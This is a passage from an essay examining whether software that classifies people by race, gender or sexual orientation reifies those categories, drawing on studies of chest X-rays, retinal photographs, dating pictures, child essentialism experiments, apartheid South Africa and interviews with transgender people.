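Annotators can also agree because they share a stereotype. Khan and Fu found that their classifiers were most likely to agree about a person labelled White if that person was blond. If every team filled its "White" category with blond people, the classifiers would agree closely, and most White people would look like doubtful cases. Khan and Fu suspect that the score for Black faces is high for the same reason, because the datasets contain a narrow range of Black people. This may be because many of the pictures came from the United States, where most people of African descent have ancestors from West or Central Africa. The contrast between Gambians and Ethiopians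 fits this explanation.

Their further claim, that there is no prior reason to expect Black people to be easier to identify, is less convincing. Feliciano's observers also agreed with each other most about daters who identified only as Black, and they agreed with those daters too. American observers and daters have learned the same conventions about who counts as Black, so a program trained on American labels should be able to identify that category easily. A stereotype may explain which faces entered the datasets, but it doesn't necessarily explain all of the agreement.

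Observers can agree with each other about a person's race but not with the person. On average, 77 per cent of Feliciano's observers classified daters who identified as both Black and Latino as only Black. A developer who kept the majority label would record a fairly reliable ground truth that omits these daters' Latino identity. Developers can detect this error only by comparing the labels with self-identified ones, not by measuring agreement among annotators.

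Balancing the categories would not correct this either, because a dataset can contain equal numbers of Black, White, East Asian and South Asian faces and still include no Ethiopians or Baloch. Khan and Fu add that wealthy countries produce most datasets and so export their own racial systems. Someone considered Black in the United States may not be considered Black in Brazil, but a program trained on American labels will apply the American boundary in both countries.

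### Software that looks for Uyghurs

The datasets above were made for research, and their users mostly wanted to test or improve other software. In 2020, Scheuerman and colleagues described a more direct use of ethnic classification, government surveillance with facial software "trained explicitly to attempt to classify and track people who appear Uyghur". The Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim people from north-western China, and the authorities were increasingly detaining them in re-education camps at the time. The account establishes what the software was for then, but not how accurate it was or how widely the police use it in 2026.

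Better accuracy can make a classifier more harmful to the people a state uses it to find. In a hypothetical city of a million people, 2,000 of them Uyghurs, a program that flags 90 per cent of the Uyghurs and 1 per cent of everyone else would flag 1,800 Uyghurs and 9,980 other people. An improved version that flags 99 per cent of the Uyghurs and 0.1 per cent of the others would flag 1,980 and 998. The improvement would spare nearly 9,000 people a false alarm but expose 180 more Uyghurs to the police.

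Software that classifies faces as Uyghur is a hard case for the charge of reification, because most of the harm comes from detention and surveillance, which a state can carry out with paper records. Apartheid South Africa classified its population without face recognition. A critic therefore has to explain what the software adds. One answer is that it can classify strangers as they walk past a camera, whereas an official with a register must first find out who someone is. It also makes appearance sufficient for suspicion, so a person misclassified as Uyghur can come under scrutiny, while a Uyghur the software fails to detect may escape it.

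Such a program fits premise 2 closely. Its developers must decide in advance who counts as Uyghur, set a threshold that labels every face as Uyghur or not, and rely on appearance to tell the two apart.

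## Whether accurate prediction makes a category natural

Neural networks can tell a patient's self-reported race from a chest X-ray, although radiologists cannot. Someone who believes that race or gender is natural can use such results against premise 1, the claim that people made the boundaries. If people had invented the category, how could a machine find it in the body? The objection has four steps:

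1. A program can predict from people's bodies alone who belongs to a group.
2. It can do so only if the bodies of members differ, at least on average, from those of other people.
3. If their bodies differ, the boundary of the group is a fact of nature.
4. So people did not make the boundary.

### The steering wheel

Step 3 is false. A program could tell British drivers from French ones almost every time in photographs taken through the windscreen, because British cars have the steering wheel on the right and French cars on the left. It would go wrong mainly on imported cars. Yet driving on the left is a convention that a government can change, as Sweden's did in 1967.

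Conventions leave marks on bodies as well as on cars. This matters because a defender of step 3 might object that a steering wheel is not part of anyone's body. British schools gave most teenagers the BCG vaccine against tuberculosis until 2005, and the injection often leaves a scar on the upper arm. The United States never vaccinated its children this way. A program could therefore use photographs of arms to separate many Britons in their forties from Americans of the same age, because the two countries had different health policies.

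Step 3 fails even when the bodily difference is innate. A program could learn to pick out adults taller than 180 centimetres, and genes explain much of the variation in height, but people chose the cutoff. Developers could train one network on the US racial categories of 1997 and another on those of 2024. If both networks were accurate, and accuracy proved that categories are natural, both sets of categories would be natural, even though they place a Lebanese American in different groups.

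The position of the wheel in this example is still a physical fact, and the program's success proves that nationality correlates with it. Accurate prediction likewise refutes the claim that a category corresponds to nothing outside people's heads. It doesn't establish what the category corresponds to, so researchers have to investigate that case by case.

### Race in X-rays

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained neural networks on three large collections of chest X-rays, using patients' self-reported race as ground truth. On new patients from the same collection, their main network reached AUCs of about 0.97 to 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On patients from the other two collections, it reached 0.91 to 0.98. Networks also predicted race from chest CT scans, neck X-rays and mammograms. Radiologists perform at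 chance on this task, according to the *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop*.

The labels were Asian, Black and White. The team left out Hispanic patients, whom the hospitals had recorded inconsistently, and groups with few patients, such as Native Americans. The networks therefore never classified some of the people whose race official forms record least consistently.

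Gichoya and colleagues then tested whether simpler facts about the patients could explain the result:

| Information used to predict race | AUC |
|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.97–0.99 |
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Diagnoses | 0.57–0.61 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and body build together | 0.65 |

None came close. Clipping the brightest parts of the image, where bone shows, made little difference, and a ninth of the picture usually worked almost as well as the whole. The networks even succeeded on images so heavily filtered that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays. But a network trained on data with equal rates of disease had an AUC of only 0.75, which fits less well with the conclusion that disease doesn't matter. A smaller training set might account for some of the drop.

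The failure to find a single cause is less mysterious than it seems, because a program can add up many cues that are nearly useless separately. Suppose that *n* independent measurements each follow a bell curve in two groups, and that the groups' averages differ by *d* standard deviations on every one. The best weighted total then gives

AUC = Φ(*d*√*n* / √2)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. If *d* is 0.2, one measurement gives an AUC of 0.56. A hundred give 0.92, and two hundred give 0.98. The geneticist A. W. F. Edwards made a similar point about genes in 2003. Two groups can overlap almost completely on every trait, with far more variation inside each group than between them, and a program can still tell most of their members apart.

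Some of the cues come from equipment. In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) reduced each X-ray to a count of its pixels in each shade of grey, which removes every shape. Their programs still predicted race with an AUC of up to 0.77. Overall brightness depends on the machine's settings as well as the patient's tissues. But when the team used only one scanner model and held voltage and exposure steady, a network given the full images scored 0.99, so those settings can't be the whole explanation. In *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, Sutariya and Petersen (2026) recount a 2024 study by William Lotter, which found that the angle of the X-ray view contributes a good deal.

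The clearest example of an equipment effect comes from intensive care. In *Bias in vital signs?*, Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) matched 844 Black patients with 844 White ones by age, gender, diagnosis and severity of illness. Heart rate, breathing rate and blood oxygen predicted race with an AUC of 0.72 when the oxygen reading came from a pulse oximeter, a clip that shines light through the skin. The AUC was 0.60 when the reading came from a line in an artery. Most of the signal therefore came from how the device responds to skin colour rather than from blood oxygen itself.

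Patients also differ in who gets ill and who gets treated. Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, found that networks recognised sex well from ultrasound videos of the heart but race poorly. They then varied how closely race and sex were correlated in the training data. The AUC for race was 0.57 when each racial group had equal numbers of men and women. It rose towards 0.84, the AUC for recognising sex, as the data approached a set in which all the White patients were men and all the others were women. The network appeared to be detecting race when it was detecting sex. Real hospital data contain many milder imbalances of this kind. In the same study, for example, 41 per cent of Black patients had chronic kidney disease, compared with 25 per cent of White patients.

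Biology may contribute as well. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) built a program that changes one feature of an X-ray at a time and records how a race classifier responds. More conspicuous bones, which may reflect denser bone, made the label "Black" more likely. The team's panel of doctors and social scientists warned that environment might explain such a difference, and added that associations with race are not biological phenomena. The warning is fair, but the panel based its second claim on the general view that race is a social construct, and nothing in the X-rays supports that claim. A difference in bone density would be a biological fact about these patients even if environment caused it.

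Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RadDiff*, conclude that non-biological factors largely drive race prediction. Their system describes in words how two sets of X-rays differ. When it compared X-rays that a classifier had confidently labelled White with those labelled Asian, it mostly listed catheters, breathing tubes and normal or abnormal findings. But the system uses the vocabulary of radiology reports, so it is unlikely to name a cue that radiologists have never noticed. In tests with known answers, its top suggestion was right only 47 per cent of the time.

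The mechanism was still unclear in August 2026, according to *AI alignment in medical imaging* (Ma, Quinzan and colleagues, 2026). The evidence so far suggests that there is a mixture of causes and that a network doesn't pick up much of this signal unless someone trains it to. Sutariya and Petersen got an AUC of 0.64 when they tried to predict race from the internal representations of a network trained only to diagnose disease.

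### What the X-rays mean for theories of race

Some philosophers hold that races are biological populations. In *A Radical Solution to the Race Problem* (2014), Quayshawn Spencer argued that the racial terms on US government forms name five populations that a genetic clustering program finds when researchers set it to produce five groups: Africans, East Asians, Eurasians, Native Americans and Oceanians. Michael Hardimon's *Rethinking Race* (2017) defends a "minimalist" concept, in which a race is a group with a distinctive pattern of visible features, a common ancestry and a geographical origin. Neither philosopher thinks that each race has its own character or that races can be ranked.

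The X-ray results would support Spencer if the networks were tracking ancestry. To find out, researchers would have to study patients whose self-reported race doesn't match their ancestry, but Gichoya and colleagues had no genetic data. Such patients are not rare. *SNVstory* (2024) reports that one genetic model placed 37 people in its African group, of whom 20 had reported their race as Black, 15 as multiracial and 2 as White. Even an accurate classifier would not solve another problem for Spencer, which is that some of the government's categories don't match the five populations. Its "Asian" category includes people from India, whom genetic clustering mostly groups with Europeans, and its new Middle Eastern category matches none of the five. The X-ray results support Hardimon even less, because his definition refers to visible features and no radiologist can see the pattern the networks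 detect.

Sally Haslanger defines race much as she defines gender. On her account, a group is a race if society privileges or subordinates its members because of bodily features that people take as signs of ancestry from some region. Race should then be predictable from the body, because visible features determine who is treated this way and the treatment affects health. The results are consistent with her account but don't confirm it, since Spencer could also accept these bodily differences.

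Other philosophers deny that races exist at all. Kwame Anthony Appiah, in *Race, Culture, Identity* (1996), and Naomi Zack, in *Philosophy of Science and Race* (2002), argued that "race" is supposed to name a kind of biological group that science has failed to find. A classifier could reach an AUC of 0.98 by combining two hundred weak cues, so that score does not show that the members of a race share an essence. Appiah does accept that people have racial *identities*, which form when a society applies labels and people live by them. A network trained on self-reported race predicts those labels.

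The X-ray findings do refute the cruder claim that racial labels have no connection with the body beyond skin colour. They also refute the claim that no combination of traits could predict the label, but they are consistent with the view that no single trait marks off a race.

### Sex in retinal photographs

In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google used a program to predict sex from photographs of the retina, the light-detecting layer at the back of the eye, with an AUC of 0.97. Such photographs show no hairstyle or lipstick, so gender expression can hardly explain the program's success. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) pointed out in a letter to an ophthalmology journal that nobody had yet replicated the result.

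Later replications scored lower. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, used pictures from UK Biobank, a large health study of volunteers. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* reports that their model had an AUC of 0.93 and an accuracy of 86.5 per cent, which fell to 78.6 per cent on pictures from elsewhere. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, studied a mixed population of eye patients and reached an AUC of 0.80.

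Anatomy probably accounts for much of the signal. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes earlier measurements in which women's retinas reflected more green and blue, the optic disc was more oval, and one artery ran closer to the centre of vision. A simple formula based on measurements like these gave an AUC of 0.78 for young adults. The dataset may matter too. Lang and colleagues found that more visible blood vessels behind the retina made their network more likely to predict "male", the reverse of what earlier research suggested. Their panel suspected that the cause was differences in short-sightedness or pigmentation among the people in the dataset.

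The same team's work on photographs of the outside of the eye shows that a network can use grooming to predict a biological trait. A network trained to detect low haemoglobin, a sign of anaemia, responded to eyeliner. Eyeliner helped predict the blood test result because women wear more of it than men, and women of reproductive age often have low haemoglobin.

The retinal results are good evidence that male and female bodies differ in unexpected places. They add little to the case that sex is natural, which already rested on far larger differences in reproductive anatomy. They have no bearing on gender identity, since UK Biobank's labels recorded self-reported sex.

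### Sexual orientation in dating photographs

Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford University published the most disputed of these experiments in 2018, in a paper reporting that neural networks judged sexual orientation from faces better than people did. They collected 35,326 pictures of 14,776 White Americans from a dating website and labelled each person gay or straight based on the gender of the partners they sought. From one picture, their classifier reached an AUC of 0.81 for men and 0.71 for women. Human judges scored 0.61 for men and 0.54 for women, according to *A Replication Study* (2019). The outline of the face alone gave 0.75 for men.

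Wang and Kosinski called their results consistent with prenatal hormone theory, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *The Dark Past of Algorithms That Associate Appearance and Criminality*. The theory holds that exposure to male hormones in the womb helps determine sexual orientation. A contested extension of the theory claims that the same hormones give gay people faces less typical of their sex.

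People choose dating pictures to attract a particular kind of partner, so the pictures contain deliberate signals. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Margaret Mitchell and Alexander Todorov surveyed 8,000 Americans in 2018 and found that gay and straight people differed in how often they wore make-up and glasses. They also suspected that camera angle played a part, because a picture taken from below makes the jaw look larger, and a program that measures outlines could treat this effect of the angle as anatomy.

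*A Replication Study* tested some of these explanations on 20,910 new dating pictures. A neural network scored 68 per cent for men and 77 per cent for women, so this time women were easier to classify. The scores were still 63 per cent for men and 72 per cent for women when the faces were too blurred to show much more than colour and brightness, which is hard to explain by jaw shape. The results also weakened the grooming explanation, because the networks' predictions held up when people changed their make-up, glasses, facial hair or pose, and pose did not correlate with orientation. The experiment confirms that dating pictures contain information about orientation but does not establish where that information comes from.

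If the hormone theory is true, attraction and facial shape share a biological cause, but the division into "gay" and "straight" still came from the search settings of a dating website. That division has no label for someone attracted to both men and women.

### The comparison with physiognomy

Several critics argue that software has revived physiognomy, the reading of character from faces. In *Excavating AI* (2019), Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen examined ImageNet, a vast collection of labelled pictures, and found photographs of people labelled "kleptomaniac" and "loser". A photograph cannot show that somebody is a kleptomaniac, and Crawford and Paglen argued that such labels rest on the physiognomists' assumption that a person's inner nature is visible.

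In *Physiognomic Artificial Intelligence*, Stark and Hutson (2022) extend this criticism to any software that infers or ranks people's character, abilities, future or membership of a legally protected group from their physical or behavioural characteristics. They want lawmakers to treat such systems as inherently unfair and deceptive.

The charge is fully justified against software that claims to detect character. An article from McGill University describes an app that told a user his broad jaw meant he commits for the long term. *Physiognomy's New Clothes*, by Agüera y Arcas, Mitchell and Todorov, criticises two papers that claimed to predict criminality from faces. One of them, by Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang (2016), compared identity photographs of convicted men with web pictures of unconvicted men, who appeared to be smiling slightly. Criminality is also a human-made category, since legislators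 decide what counts as a crime.

Stark and Hutson's definition is too broad, though. It covers the study by Gichoya and colleagues, who predicted race to warn hospitals about bias and drew no conclusion about anyone's character. It also treats an inference about group membership as the same kind of mistake as an inference about honesty. Physiognomists were wrong because jaws do not reveal honesty, but some inferences from the body are sound, as when doctors recognise Down's syndrome partly from the face.

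The comparison can also make a real danger look imaginary. If a classifier identifies gay men by their glasses and the lighting in their pictures, its accuracy is not evidence about hormones, and critics are right to reject any claim that it has found an essence. But police in a country that punishes homosexuality could use the classifier just as well if it relied only on a correlation with grooming.

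## How being classified changes people and beliefs

Premises 3 and 4 of the argument against classifiers are that the labels change what observers believe or how institutions act, and that this does harm. Labels may also change how the people who receive them see or present themselves.

Psychologists have run many experiments on how labels affect observers, but few have involved software. The evidence on institutions is historical, and the evidence on the people classified comes mainly from interviews.

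### Nouns and generic statements

Gelman and Heyman (1999), in *Carrot-Eaters and Creature-Believers*, told 115 children aged five and seven about people with particular habits, such as Rose, who eats a lot of carrots. Half the children then heard a noun ("She is a carrot-eater") and the other half heard a verb phrase ("She eats carrots whenever she can"). The children who heard the noun judged the habit significantly more stable over time and in different circumstances.

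A classifier also labels people with nouns. But "carrot-eater" was new to these children, whereas everyone who sees the label "woman" has known the word since early childhood. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the effects of labels a company invents, such as a new type of customer, than about another use of a familiar one.

Other experiments test the effect of generic statements, which describe a whole category, such as "girls like pink." In 2012 Marjorie Rhodes, Sarah-Jane Leslie and Christina Tworek did this with an invented group called Zarpies. *How generic language shapes the development of social thought* (Rhodes, Gelman and Leslie, 2025) reviews experiments of this kind, in which children look through a picture book that shows one Zarpie per page, each with a new feature. Some children hear generics ("Zarpies love to eat flowers"), some a label for the individual ("This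 Zarpie loves to eat flowers"), and some no label ("This one loves to eat flowers"). Those who hear generics are more likely to think that Zarpies are born with their habits and cannot change them. The effect lasts at least several days, and adults show it too.

The 2012 study also examined how such beliefs might pass from parents to children. The researchers led some parents to think of Zarpies as a fundamentally distinct kind of people, and those parents used more generics when they talked about the book with their children.

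A classifier's output, such as "Female, 0.98", describes one face, just as "This Zarpie" describes one Zarpie. In the experiments, labels for individuals produced less essentialism than generics did, so these results give little reason to expect a strong effect from a classifier's label alone. Generics are more likely to appear in what people say about the software, such as a news story reporting that computers recognise women by their lips.

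Psychologists also dispute what generics do. Noyes and Keil (2020), in *There is no privileged link between kinds and essences early in development*, told 240 children aged four to nine about an invented group called Vawnsies. Half heard biological generics, such as "Vawnsies have freckles on their feet", and half heard cultural ones, such as "Vawnsies think stones can come alive". In both conditions most children accepted that an individual had a feature "because" he or she was a Vawnsie, with an average of 87 per cent agreement. The researchers then described a baby whose Vawnsie mother gave it to an American woman to raise, and asked whether it would grow up with Vawnsie features:

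| Features in the generics | All children | Ages 6–7 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | 65% said yes | 69% said yes |
| Cultural | 27% said yes | 23% said yes |

The four- and five-year-olds answered similarly in both conditions, leaning towards upbringing, with 38 per cent saying yes. Generics thus persuaded children that the group was real and that it explained its members' features, but not necessarily that it was natural.

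Rhodes and colleagues reply that essentialism has several strands, and that the question about the baby measures only one. They cite an experiment in which children heard that Zarpies have striped hair because somebody teaches them to paint it. Children who heard this as a generic statement about Zarpies still came to see the group as more innate and inflexible than those who heard it about one Zarpie. The two findings conflict over inheritance, but both support the view that generics make a group seem objective. That is enough for reification in the broad sense, so it could happen even if people think upbringing produced the group.

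### Coloured T-shirts in classrooms

The psychologist Rebecca Bigler studied what happens when adults use an arbitrary category to run a classroom. In a summer programme described by the University of Wisconsin–Madison, primary-school children wore T-shirts in one of two randomly assigned colours for six weeks. Some teachers ignored the colours, while others used them for seating charts and special events and often mentioned the colour groups aloud. Patterson and Bigler (2006) recount in *Preschool Children's Attention to Environmental Messages about Groups* that, across several such studies, children came to favour their own group only when both its membership was visible and teachers used the groups.

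Patterson and Bigler repeated the experiment with 87 children aged three to five, who wore red or blue shirts for three weeks. In three classrooms the teachers said things like "Good morning, Blues and Reds", put coloured labels on the children's storage spaces and lined the children up by colour. These teachers treated the groups equally and discouraged competition. In four other classrooms the teachers ignored the shirts. This time the children favoured their own group in both kinds of classroom, although on some measures the bias was greater where teachers had used the colours.

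Visible difference was therefore enough to affect the younger children, and the effect was stronger when adults used it. *Consequences of "minimal" group affiliations in children* (Dunham, Baron and Carey, 2011) likewise found that children favoured their own arbitrary group even when nobody gave it a noun label. The result for the teachers' behaviour is also less certain than a sample of 87 children might suggest, because whole classrooms received the same treatment and there were only seven classrooms.

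These studies measured favouritism, not essentialism. A child can prefer the Reds without thinking that Reds are born red. The studies are still more relevant to premise 3 than the noun experiment, because they tested a category in use. A building that uses a gender classifier to direct visitors to different entrances uses a visible difference in the same way the teachers did. But gender and race already affect the lives of everyone who enters, so the building would influence what people think less than the teachers did with meaningless colours.

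### A randomised trial of ancestry tests

Like race classifiers, genetic ancestry tests use data from a person's body to assign categories, such as "European" and "sub-Saharan African", that many customers take to be races. Some social scientists expected the tests to strengthen racial essentialism, while others expected them to weaken it because many customers learn that their ancestry is mixed.

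Roth, Yaylacı and colleagues (2020), in *Do genetic ancestry tests increase racial essentialism?*, ran the first randomised trial of the question. The participants were 802 White Americans who had never taken such a test but were willing to. Those in the treatment group received two commercial tests and spent at least half an hour on the results. Everyone answered nine questions about genes and race at the start and again about eleven months later. The researchers combined the answers into an essentialism score:

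| Group | People | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestry tests | 377 | 0.469 | 0.463 |
| No tests | 425 | 0.468 | 0.473 |

Neither change was statistically significant. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between the two changes, calculated from the published p-values, is roughly −0.03 to +0.005. A meaningful average increase is therefore unlikely among people like these.

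The average may hide opposite effects. Roth and colleagues divided the participants into four levels of genetic knowledge, using one question about where in the body DNA is found and another about how many genes people share with mice. Among those who took the tests, the score fell by 0.040 at the highest level and rose by 0.058 at the lowest. The fall is the more reliable result, although the score of the most knowledgeable people in the control group also fell, by 0.015. Only 21 people who took the tests were at the lowest level. With four levels in each of two groups, there were also eight chances to find a change, so the p-value of 0.026 for the rise is not strong evidence.

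In earlier experiments, people who read news articles about genetic ancestry tests became more essentialist about race. Roth and colleagues point out that those articles openly supported a genetic basis for race, whereas customers who take a test have to interpret a chart for themselves. If the same holds for classifiers, a vendor's advertising could affect people's beliefs more than the classifier's labels do.

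The trial's results don't apply directly to race classifiers. An ancestry test returns percentages, and 61 per cent of the people tested learned of a non-European ancestry they hadn't known about. A classifier returns a single label with no sign of mixture, so it might be more likely to strengthen belief in sharp boundaries. But a photo tag might also have less effect, because few people will study one for half an hour.

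### Experiments with image software

No one appears to have published an experiment that measures whether people become more essentialist after seeing the output of a gender or race classifier. In *Facing Identity*, a review of research on face software, Santo (2024) finds that scholars have paid far more attention to surveillance than to how the software changes what people think a face signifies.

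*Measuring stereotype harm from machine learning errors* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2023) tested a related claim, that errors in image recognition spread stereotypes. American participants saw a page of image search results in which software had wrongly reported an object in pictures of women. Some saw errors involving a stereotypical object, such as an oven, and others saw errors involving a neutral one, such as a bowl. Participants then answered questions about who uses ovens, who tends to be the homemaker, how warm and competent women are, and how they felt about women. They also tagged and captioned other pictures so that the researchers could check whether their behaviour had changed.

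They found no statistically significant effect on beliefs, attitudes or behaviour. Wang and colleagues suggest that such effects are too diffuse and long-term for a laboratory experiment to detect. This may be true, but it means that the experiment gives premise 3 no support. Small effects are certainly hard to find. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, a researcher needs about

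*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

people in each. For a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation, *n* is about 1,570. An effect that small could still matter across the hundreds of millions of people who use photo software.

Wang and colleagues describe two earlier studies in which the proportion of women in image search results affected people's estimates of how many women work in an occupation. In one, the search results accounted for about 7 per cent of a person's opinion. But someone can revise an estimate of how many engineers are women without changing their view of what women are.

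Showing people categories can even undermine their belief that the categories are visible. Santo describes alllooksame.com, a website from the early 2000s that asked visitors to look at photographs and identify who was Chinese, Japanese or Korean. Visitors discovered how difficult this was and discussed their mistakes on a message board. A classifier that showed its errors as openly might have a similar effect, but products usually present labels without showing the errors.

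### Race classification in South Africa

Whether people believe in the categories matters less if an institution acts on them anyway. Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star examine an extreme case in *Sorting Things Out* (1999). South Africa's Population Registration Act of 1950 required the government to classify every resident as White, Coloured or Native (later renamed "Bantu" and then "Black"). The government also divided the Coloured group into subgroups, including Malay, Griqua, Indian and Chinese. Other apartheid laws used these labels to determine where people could live, whom they could marry and which schools they could attend.

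The act defined a White person as someone who obviously looked White or whom others generally accepted as White, excluding anyone who looked White but whom others generally accepted as Coloured. A Coloured person was anyone neither White nor Native. These definitions gave officials no criteria for what counted as looking White.

Officials improvised tests. In the best-known one, they pushed a pencil into a person's hair and treated the person as White if the pencil fell out. A 1962 amendment required them to consider habits, education, speech and demeanour when they judged whether somebody obviously looked White.

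The government held that race was a fact about each person, but people could appeal against their label or apply for a new one, and many did. Officials changed the race of about a thousand people a year. The minister of home affairs told parliament that in 1985 they had changed 702 people from Coloured to White, 19 from White to Coloured and 249 from Black to Coloured, but nobody from Black to White or from White to Black.

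Sandra Laing's case shows how a person's official race could change with the rules. Her parents were officially White, but she had darker skin and tightly curled hair. In 1966, when she was ten, her school expelled her and officials reclassified her as Coloured. The next year parliament made descent decisive, so that the child of two White parents was White, and officials reclassified her as White. White neighbours continued to shun her. She later left home to live with a Black man, which the law forbade a White woman to do, and tried to be reclassified as Coloured so that she could stay with her children. Bowker and Star use "torque" for the way a classification can twist a person's life when its categories conflict with the person's circumstances.

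This history supports premises 3 and 4 by the institutional route. The categories governed people's lives even though the officials who applied them had daily evidence of how uncertain the classifications were. A Coloured family who moved to a Coloured district because of the law, and sent their children to a Coloured school, would have had more in common with their new neighbours each year. The law thus made the groups more distinct, and its defenders could then cite those differences to justify it.

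With a face classifier, officials could have labelled the whole population from identity photographs in days, at little cost. A program with fixed settings would also have given the same picture the same label every time, whereas two officials might disagree. But it could still have given two pictures of one person different labels, or put siblings who did not look alike in different categories. It could not have determined whether the neighbours accepted someone as White, so it would have applied only half of the legal definition. After 1967, a child's label depended mainly on the parents' labels, which the government could look up without examining a face.

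Automation would also have made appeals more difficult. Anyone could see that the pencil test was crude. A score of 0.93 for "Coloured" would have rested on similar conventions, because annotators had chosen the labels behind it, but an applicant would have found it harder to say what was wrong with it. The laws attached to the labels would still have harmed people whom officials labelled correctly by their own rules.

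South Africa repealed the act in 1991, and its government no longer officially holds the belief that justified it. The government still collects data on race in much the same broad categories, partly to measure the inequality that apartheid caused, but people now choose their own label.

### Looping effects

The philosopher Ian Hacking described how a classification can alter the people it describes, and called the process a looping effect. It has five steps:

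1. Experts or officials define a kind of person and collect beliefs about it.
2. They apply the label to people.
3. Those people learn of the label, or others treat them differently because of it.
4. They change, perhaps by living up to the description or by resisting it.
5. The old beliefs no longer fit the group, so the experts revise them and the process begins again.

Hacking argued that people, unlike quarks, can behave differently because of how they are classified. His main example was multiple personality. When American psychiatrists revived the diagnosis around 1970, a typical patient had two or three personalities. Within about a decade the average was 17, and psychiatrists had come to expect it.

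A gender classifier could start a loop of this kind. Suppose that 1,000 women apply to join a website that uses one to admit women only, and that 600 of them wear lipstick in their pictures. The classifier accepts all 600, but it rejects 100 of the other 400. Half of those rejected then put on lipstick and try again successfully. The company later trains a new classifier on the pictures it has accepted:

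| Pictures | Women | Wearing lipstick | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All first applications | 1,000 | 600 | 60.0% |
| Accepted the first time | 900 | 600 | 66.7% |
| Accepted in the end | 950 | 650 | 68.4% |

The new classifier will learn a stronger link between lipstick and women, but most of the increase comes from rejecting women without lipstick. Only the last 1.7 percentage points come from women changing how they present themselves, which is a looping effect in Hacking's sense. Researchers who found such a trend in real data would have to separate the two causes before concluding that the software had changed anyone.

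The loop also depends on step 3. To respond directly to a label, people have to know that software is classifying them and have some idea of which features it uses. Shoppers who pass a billboard that secretly estimates their gender can't respond this way, but they could still change over time if the billboard showed men and women different advertisements and the advertisements influenced them.

### What transgender people expect from gender recognition

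In *Gender Recognition or Gender Reductionism?*, Hamidi, Scheuerman and Branham (2018) asked 13 transgender people, three of whom worked in technology, about software that classifies gender. The researchers described possible uses in marketing, security and robots, and asked the participants to imagine the software labelling them correctly or incorrectly.

All 13 participants thought that being misgendered by software could harm them, but they disagreed about whether it would be worse than being misgendered by a person. Seven thought it would. One reason was that a program may not reveal its label or accept a correction, whereas "people you can correct", as one participant put it. Another was that computers seem objective. One man said the label would come from "a more precise mathematical analysis of me" than a person's uncertain impression.

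Three participants thought being mislabeled by a machine would be about the same as being mislabeled by a person, since people design the software and share responsibility for its mistakes. Three others thought it would be better. Two of them said they would blame the technology and its designers, and the third said a machine's mistake involves less perception and intention. A machine's label therefore hurts more if the person thinks the machine is objective, and less if they think it is stupid.

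Two participants expected a looping effect. They thought that software would reinforce standards for how men and women should look, and that trans people would come to judge themselves by those standards. Participants already adjusted their appearance for human observers. One man angled his jaw in photographs to look more masculine, and another participant wore longer clothes or leaned forward to hide his chest. People might plausibly do the same for a camera they knew was classifying them.

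The interviews contain little support for the idea that a correct label would be affirming. None of the 13 participants could think of a benefit that gender recognition would offer its users. One participant, who worked in technology, came close. This participant thought that inclusive design could be "empowering" and could "normalize a lot of things for the trans community", but recommended that systems ask people for their pronouns.

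However, some people would probably welcome a correct label for the same reason that others fear a wrong one. If a trans man regards the software as an impartial judge, the label "male" may mean more to him than a friend's reassurance. But his pleasure would depend on accepting that a machine can tell who is a man. A correct label can thus benefit a person while strengthening the belief that gender is visible.

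Hamidi and colleagues acknowledge that no participant had experienced what they discussed. The interviews record what participants expected in about 2017, and people often predict their own reactions badly. The researchers also recruited through Facebook groups, community centres and personal contacts, so a count of seven out of 13 is weak evidence about trans people in general. The interviews are better evidence of people's reasons than of how common each reason is.

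As evidence of the harm of misgendering, Hamidi and colleagues cite a US survey in which 41 per cent of transgender respondents had attempted suicide at some time. Among those whose coworkers regularly misgendered them, the figure was 56 per cent. The difference is a serious warning, but it doesn't isolate the effect of misgendering, because these respondents may have faced other hostility too. The survey also included no questions about software.

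Research with the broader public has mostly examined what people think software should be allowed to infer, not how its labels affect them. In *What People Think AI Should Infer From Faces* (2022), Severin Engelmann and colleagues asked 3,745 people without expertise in AI about hypothetical uses of facial analysis in advertising and hiring. Participants rejected judgements of trustworthiness and likability in both settings, but accepted inferences about gender and skin colour for advertising, though not for hiring. Many based their answers on whether they thought a face provides enough evidence for the inference.

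Reports of harm also need interpretation. When Wang and colleagues asked people to rate how personally harmful recognition errors were, from 0 to 9, women rated stereotypical errors about women 1.06 points higher than neutral ones, while men's ratings showed no clear difference. In a later study with more objects, both men and women found it more harmful for software to report feminine clothing or cosmetics on a man than on a woman. Wang and colleagues suspect this reflects anxiety about masculinity and hostility to trans people. A developer trying to minimise reported harm could therefore end up enforcing the gender norms that critics of classifiers want to weaken.

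### Whether software only mirrors existing beliefs

A sceptic can argue that classifiers result from essentialism and do not cause it. Most infants can sort people by gender before their first birthday, according to Patterson and Bigler, and three-year-olds know many gender stereotypes. Children in many cultures assume that gender is natural, as Noyes and Keil note, and the children did not learn this from face recognition. Annotators made the same assumptions when they labelled the data used to train the software. On this view, removing the labels would change the software's output but not people's beliefs.

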